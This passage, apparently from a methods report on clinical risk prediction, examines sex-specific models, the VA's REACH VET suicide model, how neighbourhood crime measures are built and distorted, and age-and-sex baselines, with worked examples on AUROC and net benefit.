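The label is also a problem, because 31 of the 36 unstable cases in women were repairs and only five were ruptures. US guidelines recommend surgery at 5.0 cm for women and 5.5 cm for men, so sex affects the recorded outcome through surgeons' decisions as well as through the disease. A model for women could score well partly by predicting when surgeons operate. The general model also did not use sex as an input, so the comparison does not show whether adding sex would have worked as well as splitting the data.

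A much larger comparison, Markus's *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, found no benefit from training separate models for women and men. It used a primary care database to predict dementia within five years in about 31,000 people and hospital readmission within 30 days in about 45,000. The combined models could use sex as an input. For dementia, the better type of model had an AUROC of 0.838 for women when trained on everyone and 0.837 when trained on women alone. For men, training on men alone lowered the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.840. The separate models also had larger differences in error rates between the sexes, especially for dementia. Splitting the data gives each model fewer cases to learn from, so it helps only if the features relate to the disease differently enough in women and men.

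### Sex and age in heart-risk scores

Developers of heart-risk scores have enough data to model women and men separately, and routinely do so. QRISK3, which is widely used in Britain, and PREVENT both have separate equations for each sex, so smoking or high blood pressure can have different weights for women and men.

Both scores also let the effect of some risk factors vary with age. In PREVENT, diabetes and smoking multiply a younger person's risk by more than an older person's, although the older person's risk is usually higher. Age affects ten-year risk so strongly that a young adult with several risk factors can fall below the treatment cut-off. PREVENT therefore also estimates 30-year risk for adults under 60. QRISK3 includes ethnicity, which PREVENT does not, and a measure of deprivation in the patient's area.

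Fitting separate equations for women and men cannot correct for undiagnosed cases, because those cases are missing from the records used to fit the equations. *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank* estimates that doctors underdiagnose women twice as much as men for first-degree atrioventricular block, a mild heart rhythm disorder, and 1.4 times as much for dilated cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle.

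### The veterans' suicide model

Since 2017 the VA's REACH VET programme has scanned patients' records each month and flagged the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide, about 6,700 people. Staff then review their care and contact them. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that Ronald Kessler of Harvard helped cut the model from 381 variables to 61 with penalised regression, which drops variables that add little to the overall fit. Kessler says the flagged group accounts for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. That is 20 to 30 times its share of patients, but the other 97% to 98% of suicides are among patients the model did not flag.

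In 2024, The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, found that the model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no equivalent variable for any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Government data had just shown that the suicide rate rose 24% among women veterans between 2020 and 2021, compared with about 6% among men.

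The VA replied that the programme prioritises only those at highest risk, but acknowledged that "being male does have a positive value" in the model, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). Male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, so even a perfect model with a single cut-off would flag mostly men. The male weighting is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself.

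The omission of sexual trauma is harder to defend. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that officials had considered it but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. It could still be among the most powerful predictors for women, even if it is not for all patients together. Women are roughly 9% of VA patients, so even a trauma that a third of them report affects only about 3% of patients, and the proof-of-concept model used records from 2009 to 2011, when fewer women used the service. A method that selects features by how much they improve the overall fit will tend to drop one that matters mainly for a small group. Underreporting further weakens sexual trauma as a predictor. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced it, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk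 (2025)*.

In June 2025, the VA began using REACH VET 2.0, a revised model that added military sexual trauma and partner violence and removed race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that the developers used records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors. It reports that the model identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. The most informative figure for women would be the model's sensitivity among them.

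Better predictions alone may not save lives. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that entering the original programme was associated with fewer recorded suicide attempts but not with fewer suicides. A follow-up by Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, also found no reduction in deaths.

### Why age and sex meet less resistance than race

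REACH VET's revision removed race, and PREVENT omits race while keeping age and sex. Defenders of this distinction argue that age and sex directly affect the body, whereas race is a social category linked to illness largely through disadvantage, which a model could measure in other ways. A further argument for using age is that nearly everyone is young at some point and hopes to grow old, so treating people differently by age need not leave anyone worse off over a whole life. Neither argument justifies every use of age and sex.

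An experiment on criminal justice suggests that public acceptance of age and sex as inputs is limited too. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) studied tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They recruited US adults with a bachelor's degree, and 234 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. A model had rated one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants judged whether the difference was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

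The added information made no statistically significant difference. Participants called the ratings fair 54% of the time with criminal history alone, 54% with sex, 56% with race and 58% with age. But when the researchers asked directly which features a model should use, support varied widely:

| Feature | Participants who would allow it as an input |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | 91.5% |
| Age | 35.5% |
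| Sex | 17.5% |
| Race | 6.0% |

So most participants rejected age and sex as well as race. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a check on whether similar defendants get similar scores should consider age and sex but ignore race. They reason partly that rates of violence differ by age and sex, and partly that US courts examine racial distinctions most strictly under constitutional law. They also argue that the correlation between race and violence is a product of historical discrimination. None of this applies directly to medicine, where sex may affect the disease itself and a high score often leads to help instead of detention.

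The opposing view is that gendered patterns also have social causes. If a history of discrimination is a reason to distrust a correlation with race, it is also a reason to distrust one with sex, at least where the correlation comes from caring duties, sexual violence or doctors' neglect. Meredith Broussard of New York University made a version of this argument about REACH VET, telling The Fuller Project that an algorithm favouring a majority group most likely reflects systemic bias. The higher suicide rate among men shows that this inference can fail. But the objection is still a reason not to allow age and sex automatically. A developer who excludes race because it stands in for social conditions should check whether sex does too, and measure those conditions directly where possible.

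## What neighbourhood crime figures measure

A recorded crime rate depends on how many offences take place in an area, but also on how many people call the police, where officers patrol and which population the analyst divides by. Instead of police records, some health researchers use a commercial index they buy, which estimates crime partly from an area's types of housing and residents. Model inputs labelled "neighbourhood crime" can therefore measure quite different things.

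### From an offence to a patient's record

Crime records in Los Angeles typically begin with a call from the public, according to *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence Through Police Crime Data*. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026) reviews evidence that a large share of crime goes unreported, and that willingness to report varies with the type of crime, the community and people's trust in the police. A low recorded rate can therefore mean either that an area has little crime or that its residents are less willing to report it.

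Drug offences seldom have a victim who would report them, so police records of these offences depend heavily on where officers look. Lodge, Hoyo and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating exposure to neighborhood crime by race and ethnicity for public health*, point to US data showing equal rates of drug offending across racial groups. Because police watch majority-Black neighbourhoods more closely, their records miss drug offences in majority-White ones. A high count of drug offences in a Black neighbourhood reflects both drug activity and police presence, and the records alone don't show how much each contributes.

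Police then decide what to record. When several people in Los Angeles call about the same event, the department keeps one verified incident. Practices differ between departments. According to NORC, a US research organisation, more than 19,000 agencies report their figures voluntarily, in inconsistent formats and with varying quality. Crime categories also change over time. *Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment* (Pear, Smirniotis and Kagawa, 2025) uses Cleveland's gun-crime figures only from 2016 onwards, because the city's police changed how they coded gun crimes partway through the study period.

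A total crime rate is a poor measure of the danger of assault because it includes nonviolent offences, which can far outnumber violent ones. Of the 167,162 crimes that police in Durham, North Carolina, reported between April 2006 and December 2012, 13% were violent and 29% were larceny, meaning theft without force or a break-in.

Next, someone places each offence on a map. In the UK's open police data, each offence appears at the centre of the road or at the nearest landmark, as *Association of violence with urban points of interest* explains, and Durham's police shift each location by a small random distance. Both practices protect victims' privacy and usually do little harm, although they can move an offence into the next area. The lack of usable locations is a bigger problem. Pear and colleagues had none for Detroit, so they had to use death records, which place a homicide at the victim's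 home address rather than where the killing happened.

Dividing by the resident population creates a different distortion, because many people who commit or suffer offences in a city centre live elsewhere. Suppose a shopping district has 2,000 residents and 400 recorded offences a year, a rate of 200 per 1,000 residents. If another 18,000 people are there on a typical day, the rate is only 20 per 1,000 people present. Dividing by land area instead may suit a study of stress, because the number of sirens a resident hears doesn't depend on how many neighbours also hear them. Lodge and colleagues compared several measures of crime exposure for pregnant women in Durham and found a large racial gap on all of them, though its size varied with the measure and the type of crime.

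The last step is to link the figure to a patient. *Characterizing the neighborhood risk environment in multisite clinic-based cohort studies* describes converting the patient's address to map coordinates, finding the census tract (a US statistical area of roughly 2,500 to 8,000 people) and looking up that tract's indices for murder and assault. Other researchers measure crime within a set distance of the home. For example, MESA (2022), a long-running US study of heart disease, calculated crime rates within a quarter, a half and one mile of each participant's address.

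Measuring crime by area rate and by number of crimes near the home can lead to different conclusions. *Violent crime exposure classification and adverse birth outcomes* examined 11,256 births in Raleigh, North Carolina. Poor birth outcomes were associated with the violent crime rate in the mother's block group, a census area smaller than a tract, but not with the number of violent crimes within half a mile of her home.

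City limits are a problem for both methods, because a city's police records stop there. A circle with an 800-metre radius around a home covers about 2 square kilometres. If half of it lies outside the city and police recorded ten offences in the other half, dividing by the whole area gives five per square kilometre instead of the correct ten. Lodge and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the land inside Durham, but they had to exclude the 820 of the original study's 2,681 parents who lived outside the city. MESA has the same gap in Baltimore County and in the area around Winston-Salem. A health system that serves a city and its suburbs would have crime data for only some of its patients.

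### Commercial crime indices

Commercial indices fill these gaps with estimates. US health research repeatedly uses one from Applied Geographic Solutions (AGS), a supplier of demographic and marketing data. Many users get it through the mapping company Esri. Esri's *Applied Geographic Solutions (AGS)* states that the dataset "is not a database of actual crimes". AGS models each area's relative risk from the crime reports that police send to the FBI and from demographic data, some of it from the census. Esri's *Crime Indexes* suggests that health-care providers combine the indices with regional health statistics.

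Social Explorer's competing product shows most clearly how such estimates work. According to the company's *Analyze and Compare Crime Rates Nationwide*, it trained a machine-learning model on cities with detailed crime locations, using more than 100 demographic, retail and other predictors. Elsewhere, it uses the model to divide a police agency's total among small areas. Suppose an agency reports 300 robberies in a town with two districts of equal size. If, in the training cities, places as poor as the first district had twice as many robberies as places like the second, the model assigns 200 to the first and 100 to the second. It would assign the same numbers even if the robberies had actually been evenly split between the two districts.

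A crime figure made this way can bring a neighbourhood's composition into a health model under the label of crime. Some vendors exclude race, but an index built from housing and income data can still act as a proxy for it. Kalibrate, which sells a crime-risk index, says its models do not consider ethnicity, race or language. Environics Analytics describes its *CrimeStats* score as built from housing, economic and education data, but not race, religion or gender.

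Pear and colleagues trained a model to predict annual counts of violent crime in Cleveland census tracts from 55 features of each tract, including building types, poverty and racial composition. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and recorded counts was 0.89, which suggests that recorded violence is closely related to area characteristics. The most influential features included the density of houses divided into two to four homes, the share of residents near or below the poverty line, the percentage of white residents and a measure of racial segregation. The model predicted homicides poorly. It used each tract's map coordinates and data from earlier years, so it would probably do worse in an unfamiliar city.

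Two validation studies compared AGS-type estimates with police records. The first covered 1,069 census tracts policed by the Los Angeles Police Department. It compared the 2016 AGS indices, which drew on data from 2010 to 2014, with police crime rates for the same years. It used Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of figures rank the tracts. Only five of the ten indices correlated even moderately well with the police figures.

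The Los Angeles researchers also tested whether each index could sort tracts into broad groups, such as those above and below the median for recorded crime. The indices for robbery, homicide, aggravated assault, vehicle theft and personal crime reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.90. The total crime index, which earlier health studies had used most often, performed poorly. Adding census variables raised the AUROC by as much as 0.13. This helps researchers reproduce police figures, but it also ties the corrected measure more closely to the make-up of the population.

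The Atlanta study is less favourable. In *Measuring small-area violent crime*, Gobaud, Kramer and colleagues (2021) collected violent crime data from 47 police agencies in 15 counties and compared them with commercially estimated rates for the same year. Both sets of rates rose with poverty, neighbourhood deprivation and the proportion of Black residents, but the commercial estimates were more strongly correlated with all three. One would expect this if the vendor's model estimated crime partly from demographic information.

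Gobaud and colleagues used each version of the crime data to study preterm birth, controlling for characteristics of the mothers and their neighbourhoods. For white women, the association between living in a high-crime neighbourhood and preterm birth was consistent across versions. For Black women, the estimated rates gave a weaker association than the police data in every model, plausibly because the estimates overlap so much with deprivation that little of their variation remains after controlling for it. A health-risk classifier trained on the commercial estimates could therefore give crime too little weight for Black women.

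Both studies use police records as the standard, so even perfect agreement would show only that an index reproduces recorded crime, with all its gaps. Licences can limit further checks. *Impact of the built, social, and food environment on long‐term weight loss* used AGS data for Colorado, bought under an agreement that required the figures to be analysed in categories, which rules out some finer comparisons.

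### Crime inside deprivation indices

Crime can also enter a model as part of a broader measure of disadvantage. It is one of seven components of England's Index of Multiple Deprivation, with about 9% of the total weight, and has a weight of about 5% in Scotland's index. ASSIGN, a heart-risk score developed in Scotland, takes the Scottish index as an input, so recorded crime has a small, indirect effect on its results. QRISK3 uses the Townsend score, which combines unemployment, overcrowding, and car and home ownership and has no crime component. The Social Deprivation Index, used in the expanded version of PREVENT, also has no crime component.

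The English and Scottish indices also have a health component, so a model using either predicts illness partly from illness among the neighbours. To avoid a similar overlap when comparing crime with deprivation in England, the Health Foundation's *Inequalities in likelihood of living in high-crime neighbourhoods* (2024) rebuilt the index from income, employment and education alone. A model builder can do the same wherever the component scores are public.

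| Source | What the number is | Typical coverage | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records | Offences that police recorded in a place | Often ends at the city limits | Reporting and policing differ between areas |
| Commercial index | A modelled estimate, usually relative to a national average | Whole country | Follows the make-up of the population |
| Deprivation index with a crime component | Overall disadvantage, with crime as a small part | Whole country | Cannot separate crime from poverty or ill health |

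Police records are the best of the three for studying crime itself, if they cover all the patients and the developer chooses offences that victims usually report. If the aim is to capture disadvantage, a deprivation measure that excludes crime is more transparent.

### Who lives in high-crime areas

The Health Foundation calculated which groups are most likely to live in the tenth of English neighbourhoods with the highest recorded crime rates. Its neighbourhoods are large, with 5,000 to 15,000 people each. The figures leave out Greater Manchester, whose police had not supplied data for 2024.

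| Group | Share living in the highest-crime tenth of neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| White | 9.1% |
| Mixed heritage | 14.0% |
| Asian or Asian British | 16.6% |
| Other ethnicity | 18.4% |
| Black, Black British, Caribbean or African | 19.3% |
| Residents of the least deprived areas | 3.1% |
| Residents of the most deprived areas | 25.0% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 14.7% |
| Aged over 64 | 7.2% |
| Not disabled | 10.2% |
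| Disabled | 11.3% |

Deprivation makes the largest difference, and the Health Foundation notes that it partly explains the other differences. Black people are about twice as likely as white people to live in these high-crime areas, but four in five Black people live elsewhere, so in England a high crime rate is weak evidence of any one patient's ethnicity. Young adults are also more likely to live there, so in a model without age, a crime rate could pick up some of the effect of being young.

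The racial gap can be much wider in American cities. Among the Raleigh births, Black women had an average of 107 violent crimes within half a mile of home, compared with 25 for white women. In Cleveland, a quarter of the tract figures that Pear and colleagues used came from places where at least 99% of residents were Black, and another quarter came from places where about 20% or fewer were. Where segregation is that strong, an area-level feature can reveal a lot about race, but only a test on the model's own data can show how much.

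### When records are missing for some areas

Gaps in crime data are more troubling when they affect some neighbourhoods more than others. To test the effect of uneven gaps, Jiang and colleagues deleted records from some parts of Chicago and measured how the predictions of a crime model, HAGEN, changed. HAGEN predicts whether at least one offence of a given type will occur in an area during a set period. They trained it on records from January 2022 to May 2024, tuned it on the following three months and tested it on September to December 2024, for eight types of crime.

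In one set of experiments, researchers deleted between 25% and 100% of the records from the nine community areas with the least ethnic diversity. In another, they deleted half or all of the records from areas where one group formed a majority (28 Black, 19 white, 18 Hispanic and one Asian). They then counted false positives, where the model predicted a crime but police recorded none, and false negatives, where police recorded a crime the model had not predicted. False positives could draw unneeded patrols to an area, and false negatives could leave it with too few. The researchers divided each error among ethnic groups according to their shares of the area's population.

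Deleting records from areas where one group was the majority generally reduced that group's share of the false positives and increased its share of the false negatives. For six of the eight crime types, the shifts were largest for Black residents when records were deleted from Black-majority areas. Deleting records from the one Asian-majority area made little difference. For battery, deletions in Hispanic-majority and white-majority areas also had large effects on groups that were not the majority there. This can happen because HAGEN uses patterns from one area to make predictions about similar ones.

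Each group's share is a percentage of all errors, so when one group's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise. The opposite movements that Jiang and colleagues report are therefore partly arithmetic. They also deleted records at random within each area, whereas real victims decide whether to report, and the Chicago data were already incomplete. For these reasons, they call the experiment a stress test, and it does not estimate the disparities that real gaps in the records cause. It does show that where records are missing can change which group bears a model's errors. If a health model raises scores in high-crime areas, unrecorded offences would lower the scores of people living where they occur.

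Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, analyse the more general problem of a feature that is complete for one group and incomplete for another. They focus on missing entries that look like real zeros. For example, a government database may show no mental health treatment for someone whose private insurer paid for the treatment.

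The same thing happens if a developer enters zero for patients whose area has no crime data. Suppose 500 patients live in high-crime areas and have a 9% risk of some illness, and 500 live in low-crime areas and have a 5% risk. The feature is 1 for high crime and 0 for low. Now suppose that 125 of the first group live just outside the city limits, so their entry is also 0. The 625 patients with a 0 have an average risk of

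(500 × 5% + 125 × 9%) / 625 = 5.8%

A model that uses only the recorded neighbourhood crime rate gives every patient recorded in a low-crime area a score of 5.8%. The estimated difference in risk between high-crime and low-crime areas shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.2, and the 125 patients misrecorded as living in low-crime areas get scores far below their true risk. If most of these 125 patients belong to one ethnic group, the model disadvantages that group.

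Akpinar and colleagues prove that this shrinkage occurs in linear models when the true feature has the same distribution in both groups. In their tests on real data, under-reporting usually widened the gap between groups in how often a model selects people, though in theory it can narrow that gap. Knowing the correct weights does not solve the problem, because the inputs are still incomplete when the model makes a prediction. In some of their experiments, the correct weights gave less fair results than weights learned from the flawed data. Standard methods for missing data generally failed too, since they require knowing which entries are missing. A developer can mark crime data as missing for addresses outside a police department's territory, but cannot mark the offences that victims never reported.

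### How crime could affect health

Injury is the most direct route from neighbourhood crime to poor health. Pear and colleagues cite 19,651 gun homicides in the United States in 2022. But few patients are victims of serious violence in a given year, so injury cannot explain much of an association between neighbourhood crime and a common condition such as heart disease.

Stress could affect many more people. Lodge and colleagues cite studies that link living near recorded crime to higher perceived stress, poor birth outcomes, and worse heart, metabolic and mental health. The Health Foundation suggests that people who feel unsafe may also use parks and public transport less and miss the health benefits.

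Evidence that crime affects health by discouraging outdoor activity is suggestive at best. *Gender-specific associations between perceived and objective neighbourhood crime and metabolic syndrome* tested whether less walking linked crime to metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and excess fat around the waist. The study measured everything at one point in time, and its authors warn that the syndrome may precede the inactivity, since people who gain weight tend to become less active. Other differences between neighbourhoods could also produce the association.

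Stress and fear depend on how much crime residents believe there is, and recorded rates match those beliefs better for some types of crime than for others. *Assessing the role of criminality in neighbourhood safety feelings and self-reported health* combined a survey of 9,656 adults in Maastricht, the Netherlands, with police figures. The correlation between recorded and perceived crime was 0.59 for violent crime but between 0.14 and 0.38 for other types. People who felt less safe rated their health as worse, although poor health can itself make a person feel vulnerable. If crime affects health through fear, asking residents how safe they feel would measure that fear better than police data would.

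Policing may affect health too. *Association of Residence in High–Police Contact Neighborhoods With Preterm Birth* used Minneapolis police incident reports, similar to the records in other studies of crime, to measure contact with the police. Lodge and colleagues argue that the mixture of crime and police presence behind such records may affect Black and white residents differently. A model that gives the records the same weight for everyone would average over any such difference.

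Crime may also predict illness without causing it. *Predicting Low-Level Childhood Lead Exposure in Metro Atlanta Using Ensemble Machine Learning* used a crime index as one of 13 predictors of where children are exposed to lead. The paper included crime because lead exposure is often found in high-crime areas. Using the index to decide where to test children first is reasonable, but the association between crime and lead exposure could disappear once a city replaces its old pipes and paint, even if crime stays the same.

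Poverty and segregation are the most likely common causes of crime and illness. Krivo and Peterson used 1990 census and crime data from neighbourhoods in Columbus, Ohio, and found that disadvantage affected crime about equally in Black and white areas, and that differences in disadvantage accounted for the difference in crime between them. Disadvantage also harms health in many other ways, so an association between crime and illness is weak evidence that crime causes illness unless the study measured disadvantage well. Studies that control only for a rough measure of disadvantage tend to attribute some of its effects to crime.

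### Applying an area's figure to one person

Even an accurate crime rate can mislead about an individual. Suppose that an illness affects 10% of poor people and 4% of everyone else, and that crime has no effect on it. In a high-crime district 40% of residents are poor, and in a low-crime district 10% are. The average risks are

high-crime district: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 4% = 6.4%

low-crime district: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%

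A model that uses only the crime rate would be perfectly calibrated in each district. But it would give a score of 6.4% to a well-off person in the first district whose true risk is 4%, and a score of 4.6% to a poor person in the second whose true risk is 10%. With a cut-off of 5%, it would flag the first person and miss the second. Adding each patient's own income would correct both scores, and in this example the crime rate would then have no weight.

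Exposure to crime also varies within an area. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people with 200 assaults a year, 150 of the assaults might happen around a strip of bars where 500 people live. The district's rate would be 20 per 1,000 residents, but the rate would be 300 per 1,000 around the bars and about 5 everywhere else. Using smaller areas reduces the error of applying one rate to everyone in the district, but a rate for 500 people can change sharply from year to year by chance, and mapping errors affect it more. Rates for smaller areas would still miss patients' exposure during the hours they spend at work, at school or with relatives in other parts of the city.

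## Building an age-and-sex rule to compare with

Age and sex are much easier to obtain than a neighbourhood crime rate, so developers should find out how well age and sex alone predict the outcome before they judge any more elaborate input. The simplest way is to test an age-and-sex rule, which flags everyone in certain groups, such as all men under 35.

The rule costs almost nothing, staff can apply it without software, and patients can see why it flagged them. It also provides a baseline for judging a model, since an AUROC of 0.76 is less impressive if age alone reaches 0.76 in the same patients. Researchers often skip this comparison. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 13 published studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from speech reported how well demographic information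 alone would have done.

### Making the comparison fair

The developer uses the training set to calculate the share of people with the outcome in each combination of age band and sex. The bands should be wide enough to contain a reasonable number of cases. The developer then adds groups to the rule in descending order of risk until it flags as many people as the programme can handle or the next group's risk is below the cut-off. Without changing the rule further, the developer applies it to the same held-out people as the model, to predict the same outcome.

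Choosing the groups after looking at the test data would give the rule an unfair advantage. Suppose there are 14 groups of 500 people, all with a true risk of 2%, so each should have about ten cases. Luck alone would give at least one group 15 or more cases roughly 70% of the time. A rule built around that group would look good on this test data but do no better than guessing on new data.

A fixed rule only divides people into two groups. Many researchers instead fit a small logistic regression to age and sex, which is harder to beat because its score can rank people. *Automated opportunistic screening for low bone mineral density* describes a deep-learning model that uses brain CT scans, age and sex to detect weak bones. The researchers also trained a regression on age and sex alone and compared the two AUROCs with DeLong's test, which estimates whether chance could explain the difference.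 This comparison shows whether the scan adds anything to age and sex.

Beating age and sex is still a weak test of a model. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) recommend a baseline that is simple, directly interpretable, properly tuned for the task and judged partly by its clinical usefulness. They rebuilt a published neural network for detecting heart disease and compared it with a logistic regression that used the same clinical data. On the original dataset, the network was 90% accurate and the regression 87%, but on data from other sites, the regression was 74% accurate and the network 70%. A model that beats the age-and-sex rule should therefore also be compared with a well-built regression that uses the usual clinical inputs.

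### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 of the 10,000 adults in a test set have the outcome. The age-and-sex rule flags all 2,000 men under 35, and 100 of them have the outcome. A model also flags 2,000 people, and 110 of them have the outcome, including 50 of the 500 people with the highest scores.

| Measure | Age-and-sex rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 55% |
| Specificity | 80.6% | 80.7% |
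| PPV | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy (share of all people classified correctly) | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Cases found if the programme can contact only 500 people | 25 | 50 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 people at a 4% cut-off | 20.8 | 31.3 |

The model looks barely better than the rule on the first four measures, and even the ten extra cases it finds could be due to chance. If both methods find the same 60 cases, the model alone finds another 50 and the rule alone finds another 40. When two equally good methods disagree on 90 cases, their totals differ by ten or more about one time in three.

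The model does better than the rule when staff can't call everyone flagged. The rule doesn't rank the 2,000 men it flags, so staff who can make only 500 calls would have to choose at random and would reach about 25 cases. Calling the 500 people with the highest model scores would reach 50.

Net benefit also separates the two. At a 4% cut-off, each false positive counts for 0.04/0.96, or 1/24, of a case found:

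rule: 100 − 1,900/24 = 20.8

model: 110 − 1,890/24 = 31.3

The rule is worth using because its net benefit is higher than that of flagging nobody (zero) or everybody (−208), but the model's is 50% higher still. All of the model's net benefit comes from its top 500 people, who include 50 cases and 450 non-cases, giving 50 − 450/24, or 31.3. The other 1,500 people it flags include 60 cases, which is exactly 4%, the point at which the benefits and harms of acting cancel out. At a 5% cut-off, the rule's net benefit would fall to zero, because exactly 5% of the men it flags have the outcome.

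The model's advantage looks smaller when measured by AUROC. For a rule that only flags or doesn't flag, AUROC equals the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.653 here. The model's AUROC depends on how it orders everyone. If it sorts people into three levels (the top 500, the next 1,500 and the rest), its AUROC is 0.690. That is only 0.037 higher, even though the model finds twice as many cases among the first 500 people. The difference is small because most of the pairs that AUROC counts have little to do with who is at the top of the list.

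Accuracy is the least useful measure here. Flagging nobody would be correct for 9,800 of the 10,000 people, or 98%, which is more accurate than both the rule and the model but finds none of the cases.

These totals don't show who benefits. The rule finds no cases among women or among men aged 35 and over, although half of all cases are in those groups. The 110 cases the model finds might include many from these groups or almost none.

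### Good ranking with poor estimates

Measures can also disagree because a model ranks people well but gets their risks wrong. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (Williamson, Tazare and colleagues, 2022) used the records of almost 12 million adults in England to predict death from COVID-19 within 28 days. One of its models did not account for how widely the virus was spreading. During the period with the most infections, that model's C-statistic, a measure closely related to AUROC, was 0.93, but its average predicted risk was 0.0038%, about a tenth of the actual 0.0374%.

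Such a model could still be used to rank people for vaccination, but not to identify who is above a fixed risk cut-off. An age-and-sex rule with published risks for each group would have the same problem, since those risks would also go out of date as infections rose.

A model can have a high AUROC and still be of little clinical use. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the winning team reached an AUROC of 0.868 in cross-validation on data from two hospitals. The organisers also scored entries on a scale that rewarded timely warnings and penalised missed cases. According to Wolfrath and colleagues, the five best teams all scored below zero on this scale at a third hospital. The change of hospital, and not just the choice of measure, contributed to those low scores.

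### Age alone for heart disease

The case for using age alone is strongest in screening for heart attacks and strokes. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, simulated 500,000 people with the age and sex mix of England and Wales. They calculated each person's risk from age, sex, smoking, diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure, using an American heart-risk score called the Framingham equations. They then determined who had a heart attack or stroke by a random draw based on that risk.

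They compared two ways of choosing people for preventive drugs. One treated everyone from the age of 55. The other tested people every five years from the age of 40 and treated those whose ten-year Framingham risk reached 8%. Both detected 86% of first heart attacks and strokes. The age rule had a false-positive rate of 24%, compared with 21% for Framingham, and required ten years of treatment rather than nine for each year of life gained without cardiovascular disease. But it needed no tests, so if an assessment cost £150 and a year of drugs £200, each year gained cost £2,000 with the age rule and £2,200 with Framingham.

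Wald and colleagues judged that using sex as well as age would have made little difference in practice, and they saw no reason for separate cut-offs. With the same overall detection rate, these would be one or two years lower for men and three or four years higher for women.

In *Screening for cardiovascular disease using age alone*, Smith (2011) recounts that peer reviewers called the paper both "radical" and "unsurprising". Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, agreed that the two methods are "effectively the same".

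That conclusion depends on the age range. Over ages 0 to 89, the AUROC was 0.89 for age alone and 0.90 for five-yearly Framingham tests. Over ages 40 to 89, it was 0.79 for age alone and 0.83 for five-yearly Framingham tests, or 0.86 with annual tests. Children almost never have heart attacks, so including them raises the AUROC of any score that uses age. The narrower range is a better guide to what blood tests add, because the decision about whether to give statins doesn't arise for children. Wald and colleagues defend the wider range because it gives a standard population and captures every event.

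The age rule also misses everyone who has a heart attack before 55, however high their blood pressure. Framingham has a milder form of this weakness. With the 20% cut-off then standard in Britain, testing every five years would have missed 52% of events among people in their fifties but only 5% among those over 70. Because age dominates such scores, *Modeling the costs and long-term health benefits of screening the general population* suggests evaluating screening separately in each age group.

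The simulation generated heart attacks and strokes from the Framingham equations, which favoured Framingham by making its estimates correct by design. But it treated risk factors such as smoking and blood pressure as unrelated among people of the same age and sex. If these factors tend to occur together, real risks vary more than the simulated ones did, and measuring the factors would be more useful than it was in the simulation. Wald and colleagues wanted confirmation from a study that followed real people.

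### COVID-19 models against age alone

Early in the pandemic, researchers published prediction models faster than anyone could check them. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) tested 22 models on the same 411 patients, who were admitted to a London hospital between February and April 2020 and 115 of whom died. Seventeen of the models were specific to COVID-19, and the other five were older scores for emergency or hospital patients.

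Ten models predicted death, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.76, while age alone reached 0.76. The other 12 predicted deterioration, meaning death or the need for breathing support. The best single predictor of deterioration was the patient's blood oxygen level on arrival, which also reached 0.76, and the best models reached 0.78. Gupta and colleagues then recalibrated every model and both single predictors to the London data, so that poor calibration would not disadvantage any of them. Even so, no model had a consistently higher net benefit than the single predictor for its outcome.

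This is strong evidence against adopting those models as they stood, but weaker evidence that nothing could improve on age. The 95% confidence interval for age alone was 0.71 to 0.81, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. A smaller study, *Disease progression of 213 patients hospitalized with Covid-19 in the Czech Republic*, also found that five published models did about as well as age alone or notably worse.

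AUROCs from different studies can't be compared, because they depend partly on which patients were included. *Development and external validation of prognostic models for COVID-19* reports that 4C, a later score recommended for UK hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.767 in its original validation and 0.753 in another set of patients. These figures are close to the 0.76 for age in London, but they don't show that 4C is no better than age. Age would have a lower AUROC in a hospital where all the patients were elderly, and 4C might too.

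Williamson and colleagues found that how well age predicts risk depends strongly on which patients are included. The table gives C-statistics for their first test period. The full model used 36 predictors, including age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and many illnesses.

| Age group | Age and sex only: women, men | Full model: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 69 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.93 |
| 70 to 79 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.85, 0.79 |
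| 80 and over | 0.64, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.66 |

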